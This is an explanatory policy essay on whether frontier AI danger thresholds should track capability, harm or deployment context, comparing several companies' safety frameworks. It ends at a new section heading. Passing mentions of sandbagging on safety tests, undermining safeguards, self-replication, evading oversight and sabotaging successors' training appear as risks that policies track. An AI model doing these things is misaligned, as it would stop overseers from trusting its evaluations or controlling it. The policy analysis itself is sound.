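# Should thresholds for dangerous AI track what a system can do or what it causes in context?

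## What are the three ways to say that an AI system is dangerous?

In AI policy, a threshold is a condition, set in advance, that triggers a safeguard. When a system meets the condition, its developer must test it further, secure the model's files, restrict who can use it, or stop altogether. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. These policies list the risks a company tests for and the steps it will take once a system crosses a threshold. Some laws also contain thresholds.

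Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes two components. The company sets the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous without extra protection, and it commits to adding that protection when a system meets them, or to halting if the protection looks too weak. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls these if-then commitments. A hypothetical example is that if a model can talk a novice through making a nerve agent, nobody outside the company gets access until the model's refusals withstand determined attempts to break them. It helps to settle this early, partly because safeguards against severe harms can take a long time to build, as Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, and because decisions without a preset line tend to become ad hoc.

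The main difficulty in defining a dangerous AI system is choosing the condition that makes it dangerous. That condition can be an ability, a harm or a setting, and the choice matters because the same system can count as dangerous under one condition but not another.

### Ability, harm and setting

A capability-based approach classifies a system by what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw out its abilities. The Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A system that can do this meets the condition regardless of who asks for the instructions, or whether anyone asks at all.

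An effects-based approach classifies a system by the harm it causes, either estimated beforehand or observed afterwards. A threshold that limits both the likelihood and the severity of harm is a risk threshold. Aviation regulators use one when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum also describes an outcome-based threshold, in which a developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This is an in-between form because the threshold is defined by harm, but much of the testing still measures ability.

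A context-based approach classifies a system by who uses it, for what purpose, with what access and under which safeguards. The same language model might count as dangerous in the control room of a power grid but harmless on a shop's help page. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend that policymakers decide whether a setting is "high-stakes". Their candidates include critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research.

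Beside these stands the compute threshold, a trigger stated in the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, place it next to risk and capability thresholds and note that the types differ in function as well as in metric. Compute is easy to count, and models with more of it have tended to be more capable. But the count misleads in both directions. Better algorithms let a small model acquire a harmful ability below the line, while large models with only benign abilities pile up above it and take up the evaluators' time. The Forum therefore sees compute as at best a first filter, a way of picking the models that deserve a closer look. A model that passes the count has earned a test; nobody has yet learned whether it is dangerous. (The figures that legislators have chosen come up with the laws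 themselves.)

Compute, capability and risk are, roughly in that order, increasingly close to harm and increasingly hard to measure. The Forum calls capability an effective compromise because it lies between the other two. Context doesn't fit this order. For example, whether a model can be downloaded is usually simple to check and bears directly on harm, but it doesn't indicate what the model can do.

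### What chemicals regulation does with the same problem

Regulators of chemicals have argued over a version of this choice for decades, and they have a settled vocabulary for it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in HSE's *What is classification?*, defines hazard as the potential for something to cause harm. Risk is the chance that the hazard will harm somebody or the environment, together with how serious that harm could be. A supplier in Britain has to classify a substance by its hazard whatever the tonnage. Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* has the relation as a formula:

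Hazard × Exposure = Risk

A sealed drum of acid and an open bath of the same acid present the same hazard but very different risks. The agency adds that hazard data apply anywhere in the world because they concern the substance, but exposure depends on working conditions, waste handling and climate, so somebody has to assess it locally.

ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) describes two ways to regulate chemicals under EU law. Under the generic risk approach, officials regulate the most harmful substances based on their intrinsic hazards and a general concern about exposure. Under a specific risk assessment, they make detailed calculations for particular uses. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, wants hazard to be the main consideration for the worst substances.

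Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) argue in *The codification of hazard* that when regulators sort substances into yes-or-no hazard classes, they treat everything in a class as equally bad, even though the dose that induces tumours in animals varies between substances by a factor of up to a billion. Even the categories "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic reflect the strength of the evidence rather than potency. One of the ten authors worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta, but the billionfold range comes from the EU's own guidance. The paper proposes that regulators keep using hazard but grade it in several bands or on a continuous scale. The same criticism applies to a capability threshold that sorts AI systems into only two classes, and applies less to one with several tiers.

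In AI, capability corresponds to hazard, and exposure depends on who can reach the system, with which tools and past which safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, calling capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A better score on a test leads to harm only if attackers want to use the ability and targets are vulnerable to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the threat landscape, which makes it harder for a company to justify how strong its safeguards should be.

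The analogy is imperfect because a substance's toxicity is fixed, whereas what an AI system can do changes with its prompts, documents and tools. A model with no skill at cyberattack may gain some when its operator pastes the manual for an attack tool into its instructions. Unlike an AI system, a substance also has virtually no tendencies of its own.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether a system causes harm depends on what it can do (capability), what it tends to do (propensity) and what its surroundings let it do (opportunity). GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, usually declined requests for harmful text, but users who tricked it past its refusals got the text, so it was capable of writing it even though it tended not to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that evaluators test capabilities to assess a hazard and need propensities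 to judge how likely harm is to follow. It also describes the science of measuring either one as being at an early stage.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In a standard model from educational testing, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

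where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they use two limits, a lower one b₁ and an upper one b₂, and multiply two such curves:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The resulting curve is hill-shaped, because success is most likely when a propensity is neither too weak nor too strong. Take a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system that takes the first and a reckless one that takes the third both do worse than a system that takes the second. Across six families of language models, propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. The tasks were deliberately easy multiple-choice questions about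 things like a preference for red over blue or a taste for risk. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that capability and propensity can be measured separately, but not that anyone can yet forecast dangerous conduct. It also suggests a problem for drafting thresholds, since a single upper limit suits an ability much better than a tendency that can cause failure when it is too weak or too strong.

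Opportunity covers three things that Stix and colleagues call extrinsic factors. Deployment context is the system's intended use and its environment. Affordances are the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are its authorisations to use those resources. For example, an agent may be able to see a company's payment system without having the authority to send money. Stix and colleagues concentrate on these factors because operators can restrict access today, while how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of human control remains poorly understood.

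Affordances also complicate the word "capability" itself. In 2023 Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separated three senses of it:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose files sit in cold storage is still absolutely capable of conversation.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Without an internet connection, a system that knows how to browse the web is not contextually capable of browsing.
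- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from where it stands. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find an online calculator, which brings the sum within reach.

New affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged. A company that connects an existing model to the internet changes what the model can do in practice without training it further, so Sharkey and colleagues want an audit before any such change. Companies usually intend a capability threshold to track absolute capability, or as much of it as testers manage to bring out. The definitions of contextual and reachable capabilities already include the setting.

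### One model in three settings

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. At first, the model runs on isolated machines in the developer's laboratory. Later, the developer lets vetted security teams that repair such flaws use the same model through a monitored service. Finally, the developer posts the same model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download.

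| Setting | By capability | By effects | By context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline in the laboratory | Over the threshold | Low expected harm, mostly from theft or an accident | Restricted: staff only, no network |
| Open to vetted defenders | Over the threshold | Uncertain: misuse by a few users against flaws that the others repair | Intermediate: known users, stated purpose, monitoring |
| Downloadable by anyone | Over the threshold | Highest expected harm of the three, by an amount someone has to estimate | Unrestricted: any user, any purpose |

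A capability threshold gives the same result regardless of who uses the model, so a developer can learn that the model needs safeguards before anyone outside has used it. But the result gives no reason to treat a team of defenders differently from everyone on the internet, so the developer has to make that distinction in the safeguards.

The context column has the opposite gap, because a rule about access alone ignores ability. It would put a downloadable poetry generator in the same class as the downloadable flaw-finder. A context-based rule may also take effect late, since it gives little cause for concern while the model is in the laboratory, and the developer can't recall the copies once the weights are public. The Carnegie Endowment piece explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse. The model's good propensities therefore protect outsiders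 only as long as the developer keeps the weights private.

Only the effects column uses both kinds of information. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes estimating expected harm from a model's capability and its release conditions, as the example seems to require. These estimates involve a great deal of guesswork. Even the laboratory row needs an estimate of the chance of theft, and Sharkey and colleagues expect the most capable systems to attract the most thieves, so capability itself increases exposure. The estimate of harm can also change without any action by the developer, if attackers become more skilled or the owners of the vulnerable software fix its flaws.

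The best choice may depend on the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours strict capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, provided there are good tests that track the danger. For misinformation, where much of the harm comes from how and where people deploy a model, it suggests considering risk estimates and propensities together.

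### What the Seoul commitments left open

Governments could have picked one approach at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but they did not. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, promised there to publish safety frameworks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them.

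The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, let companies define thresholds using "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other relevant factors, provided it is possible to assess whether a system has breached the threshold. Pistillo notes that this wording is in a footnote. The main text leans towards risk, since companies may go ahead only if they judge that residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. This test fits poorly with a capability threshold, because most safeguards reduce risk without changing the system's absolute capability.

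The governments' statement from the same summit was at least as broad. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that this includes agreeing when model capabilities could pose severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* quotes criteria from the statement that include capabilities, propensities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse, deployment contexts and reach. The companies were free to choose their type of threshold, and in February 2025 the Forum described capability thresholds as the most common type in their frameworks.

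## What do the AI companies' thresholds measure?

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, compared the published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. This is consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's remark that capability thresholds are the most common type. But what a company would have to observe before it acted depends on the wording of its thresholds, which is much more mixed than the label "capability threshold".

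Three frameworks show the mixture well. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and seems to have still been the latest in early December 2026. OpenAI was applying it in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the top cyber level for its Astra model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The table sorts their thresholds by what the wording measures.

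| Threshold | Condition, in brief | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Capability, by comparison |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or makes a threat without human help | Capability |
| OpenAI, cyber, High and Critical | Automates attacks; at Critical, on many hardened systems or by novel strategies | Capability |
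| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Has the impact of a skilled assistant for every researcher | Effect inside the company |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Is a superhuman research agent, or yields a model generation in a fifth of the time | Capability or observed effect |
| Google, weapons and cyber | Gives attackers help that adds expected harm at severe scale | Estimated harm |
| Google, manipulation | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with harm on the same scale | Capability, context and estimated harm |
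| Google, research acceleration | Has already sped up AI progress substantially | Observed effect |
| Google, research automation | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Capability |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Is able enough that Google can't rule out a loss of human control | Capability, tied to possible harm |
| Anthropic, known and novel weapons | Helps people with basic training, or replaces rare experts | Capability, by comparison |
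| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | Has wide access and heavy reliance, and could plausibly carry out sabotage | Context, capability and possible harm |
| Anthropic, automated research | Can replace all research staff, or AI progress has doubled in speed | Capability or observed effect |

### OpenAI chooses by harm and tests by ability

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It reaches Critical when its abilities carry a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Safeguards must be ready before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

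For biological and chemical weapons, a model is rated High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. The baseline is what those novices could do without the model but with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, such as a search engine. So a tester has to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the system than without it. A model is rated Critical if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once someone connects it to the right equipment, completes the whole production cycle unaided.

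The cyber levels describe tasks a model can do. A High model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model can find and write zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) for many hardened critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies against such targets given only a goal.

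OpenAI lists the harm it fears in a separate column beside each ability. Next to the novice threshold, for instance, it expects biological or chemical terror attacks to become more likely and more frequent. The threshold takes effect without anyone having to estimate how much more frequent they would become. OpenAI tests for the ability and lists the harm to explain why the ability matters.

AI self-improvement is the exception. OpenAI defines its High level by an effect on a particular workplace. The model's impact must be equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level has two signs, which OpenAI labels leading and lagging. The leading sign is an ability, that of a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging sign is an event: the company has produced a generation's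 worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. At OpenAI's example speed, a step that used to take about twenty weeks would take four. Anyone who waited for the lagging sign would find out some months late that the model had reached the Critical level.

Before any of these thresholds exists, OpenAI has to decide that a risk deserves one. It applies five tests:

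1. **Plausible.** Someone can trace a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The path leads to harm on the scale described above.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using tools such as those of 2021.
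5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent or repair it.

OpenAI therefore does much of its assessment of harm when it selects risks, before anyone tests a model. Four of its five tests for selecting a risk are about the outcome, and only "measurable" is about the evaluations. This makes the later capability tests simpler, but it can also exclude a risk for reasons unrelated to how able the models are. A large harm that builds up slowly, and that society could in principle repair, fails the last test. A serious risk also fails the "measurable" test if nobody has yet worked out how to test for it.

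The first version of the framework, for example, had a Critical level for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in version 2 because, it said, the risks don't fit the framework's criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He has a point, at least about the extreme version. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be alarming to own, however quickly or slowly the harm followed. Google, as the table shows, still has a threshold for manipulation.

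Risks that fail a test can still become what OpenAI calls Research Categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. The five categories are acting alone over long periods, sandbagging (performing differently in safety tests than under real conditions), surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI describes the concern about sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "ability and propensity", so it recognises tendencies as part of the danger but hasn't set levels for them.

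An early reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, preferred version 2's structure and thought it was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber". The cyber threshold matters so much because cyber is the only category in which a High rating by itself triggers safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) in large-scale internal use. A High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls, which is odd because a model that works as an engineer for every researcher has a lot of access to the company's own systems.

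### Google defines ability and writes down harm

Google built its framework mainly around Critical Capability Levels. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define a level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow one of those paths. By that definition, the levels are purely capability thresholds.

By contrast, a model reaches the published level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift in certain reference scenarios to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition of the cyber level ends with the same phrase. A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI. Anyone who took "expected harm" literally would have to estimate three things that are not properties of the model: how many people would attempt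 an attack, how many more would succeed with the model's help, and how much harm each success would do.

In practice Google relies heavily on what it calls early warning evaluations, which measure dangerous abilities. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing time that outsiders would probably give it, and Google may add expert assessments and other evidence. So Google defines its thresholds by harm but decides whether a model has reached them largely by measuring its abilities. Inferring harm from ability takes judgement, and Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Two careful people could look at the same test scores and disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold, especially since Google, unlike OpenAI, puts no figure on "severe".

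Google's wording still has an advantage. If hospitals stockpile a vaccine or software makers fix their flaws faster, the same ability adds less expected harm, and Google can account for that without rewriting its levels. By contrast, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An outsider can check a benchmark score far more easily than an estimate of expected harm, though a poor benchmark makes the score less useful.

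Google's manipulation level, which it marks as exploratory, combines all three approaches. The model has to be able to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in identified high-stakes contexts, and the result has to be additional expected harm at severe scale. A model reaches the level for research acceleration only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates, so ability alone is not enough.

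Google's own rate of progress is decent evidence of what a model can do in AI research, because Google doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does. With weapons or cyberattacks, outsiders may work much harder than Google's testers did to draw out a dangerous ability, so the tests have to err on the side of caution. Relying on its rate of progress has the same weakness as OpenAI's lagging sign. Google partly addresses this with a separate level for a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

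Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover smaller harms that could appear before a model reaches a critical level. Google calls these harms significant but not severe. Tracked levels are separate from Google's alert thresholds, which sit just below a critical level and are used to identify models that may cross it before the next full assessment. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risk is down to an acceptable level.

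Google has two tracked levels so far. The one for weapons covers help to the same low- and medium-resourced people, where it poses a material risk of significant but not severe attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Nobody has to show that the model would do this, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims it is safe.

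Google considers propensity one step later, when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk. It may accept that risk at the stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This order seems reasonable, because testers are much better at measuring abilities than tendencies. The new levels also partly address chemicals researchers' complaint about yes-or-no hazard classes, but only partly, because cyber and manipulation have no tracked level yet.

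### Anthropic puts three kinds of condition in one column

Anthropic labels its column of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold", and the two entries on weapons are about capability. For known chemical and biological weapons, the condition is that a system can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The condition, revised in May 2026, is now that the system can stand in for scarce human experts.

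Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. A model is over the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI, so the companies measure uplift from three different starting points.

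Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows how the company applies these conditions. Experts who worked through attack scenarios with the model scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded from these scores, and from evidence of weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. For known weapons, it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model met the threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. This is a cautious way to use a capability threshold, because doubt about the ability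 is enough to trigger the safeguards.

The entry on high-stakes settings, by contrast, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. It must also be plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Reliance and access are facts about use, autonomy and concealment are abilities, and sabotage is a possible effect. For the near term, Anthropic has in mind AI companies themselves, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

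A company can therefore cross this threshold without training anything, by entrusting more to an existing model. The same model on an isolated machine would not cross it. Sharkey and colleagues argue similarly that a developer should commission an audit before giving a model new affordances.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses this danger through eight claims, which are also a mixture. One claim, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is about the expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows of. A third, about tendencies, is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A further claim relies on safeguards. The overall risk estimate can change even when abilities haven't. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm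 from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### What counts as doubling the speed of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has caused the most trouble. The company is concerned about any field in which very fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it tests only for AI research. Either of two conditions is enough to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the staff's. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

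Doubling has a particular meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain becomes

9 × 9 = 81

and not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would be a weaker condition, because twice the input to research doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The first wording, in version 3.0, spoke of compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic (2026) explained in April that some readers could have taken it to mean productivity.

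In July, Anthropic resolved another ambiguity. If progress has been ninefold a year, a chip shortage might have cut it to threefold had researchers worked without AI, while with AI's help it stays at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold progress also make ninefold, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It argues that the trend might then continue, and it wants to detect the beginning of a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

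This is a reasonable choice if the worry is a runaway, but it makes the threshold insensitive to how much of the work AI already does. In the chip-shortage example, the company would depend on AI for half its rate of progress, and if chips became plentiful again, progress could speed up sharply and immediately.

The difference became a matter of dispute in November 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the threshold did not apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That range includes the doubling specified in the threshold. However, the estimate doesn't settle the question if it compares Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, because Anthropic's wording requires the actual pace of progress to double.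 For the previous model, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling due to AI and had found the model far from able to replace its researchers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that.

Mowshowitz's broader complaint is harder to answer. He thinks Anthropic's decisions on new models are mostly good, including its decision that Mythos 5.2 remained below the novel-weapons threshold. But he also thinks they are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then people decide. He wants to know what number would have triggered the threshold, but most of these thresholds have no such number.

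### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Until February 2026, crossing a threshold had a fixed consequence at Anthropic. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't introduce required safeguards at once, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. This was an if-then commitment of the kind the Carnegie Endowment describes.

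Version 3.0 kept thresholds but loosened the commitments that apply when a model reaches one. Beside each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This replaces the earlier lists of specific controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid for models that nobody had built yet.

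The main defence of the change is that developers face a collective action problem. The total danger depends on all of them, so if one company paused development to build safeguards while its rivals carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

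Anthropic may also have had a more practical reason for the change, which is that the old rule required a definite answer and the tests no longer gave one. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

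Earlier versions had already moved in this direction. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also demoted one threshold, for a model able to survive and copy itself without human help, to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them. The company had adopted the threshold partly to have something in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and later concluded that the ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't call for stronger safeguards. This shows what can go wrong when a company sets a capability threshold without working out what harm the capability could cause.

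The case against version 3.0 is that breaches are harder for outsiders to catch. Under the old rule they could do so fairly easily, because Anthropic was in breach if a model had the ability and the safeguards were missing. Whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic itself warns that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on each Risk Report. They need approval from the board and from the trust that oversees the company only if the decision rests largely on comparing Anthropic's risk with that of other developers.

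The new version still commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its existing protections against known weapons. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months with an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards, which the old policy did not require. Once a model crosses the disputed research threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report covering that model if the public version leaves out important information. The dispute over the factor of 1.9 could therefore affect whether a report gets outside review.

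Anthropic has replaced a capability threshold that triggered safeguards with one that triggers a risk assessment. The change makes better use of information about harm and context, but it also makes the company's promise much harder to check.

### Where Anthropic keeps its cyber threshold

The table in Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although OpenAI and Google both have one. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic named cyber as one of four catastrophic risks for lawmakers to address. In its September system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 the strongest models for cyber tasks that it had released, and covers those abilities in a separate chapter from the one on the scaling policy.

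Anthropic's threshold for cyber offence is outside its scaling policy, in the Frontier Compliance Framework it published shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect. The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers and also covers weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and will meet other obligations elsewhere. Manipulation is also missing from the scaling policy, but the system card refers to a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold" and reports an inconclusive result, partly because the test used simulated people.

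OpenAI also has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. But OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation". OpenAI's cyber threshold is therefore in its voluntary policy, while Anthropic's appears only in its legal compliance documents.

Anthropic has cyber safeguards even though its scaling policy has no entry for cyber. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, blocks many risky cyber tasks, and Anthropic planned to relax those blocks in Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had vetted. Since both versions have identical weights, and so the same underlying abilities, the company is basing the difference in safeguards on who the user is and what they are using the model for.

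### Meta starts from outcomes, and others start from use

Meta's February 2025 framework used outcome-based thresholds of the kind the Forum describes for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario would reach the highest level, and Meta would stop development. A model that gave significant help without making the whole scenario possible would fall into the level below, and Meta would hold it back from release. Meta based the thresholds on outcomes because abilities change as the technology develops, but the outcomes that people want to prevent stay much the same.

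OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own five tests, and the similarity is clearest in "net new". But OpenAI applies that idea once, when it decides whether to track a kind of risk, while Meta applied it to each model. "Uniquely" is a strict test for a single model. A system that made an attack ten times easier would not uniquely enable it if a determined group could already carry it out without the system, so Meta's framework relies almost entirely on the level below.

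Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA give more weight to how a model is used, and none of them is among METR's nine. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise domain-specific risks rather than catastrophic risk alone. Cohere sells language models to businesses and considers the risk to depend on the setting in which a customer uses the model. It therefore focuses more on likely harms in that setting, such as insecure code or discriminatory results. NVIDIA rates a model by its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy, which suits a company that makes many models for particular industries.

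Naver, a South Korean internet company, sorts systems by whether they serve a general or a special purpose and by how much they need guardrails. If the need is high, Naver can still release a special-purpose system to authorised users, but it holds back a general-purpose one until further safety measures are in place. Naver therefore treats the same level of concern differently depending on who will have access, which a pure capability threshold does not allow.

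These schemes make sense for companies that know what their customers are doing. They would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot or a downloadable model, because the developer has to choose safeguards before users decide what to use the system for.

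## How would a threshold based on harm work, and compared with what?

A company that applied Google's "expected harm" wording literally would need a limit on harm, an estimate of how much harm its model adds, and a baseline to measure that added harm against. Aircraft and nuclear regulators have long used such limits, but AI developers would find their methods hard to copy.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

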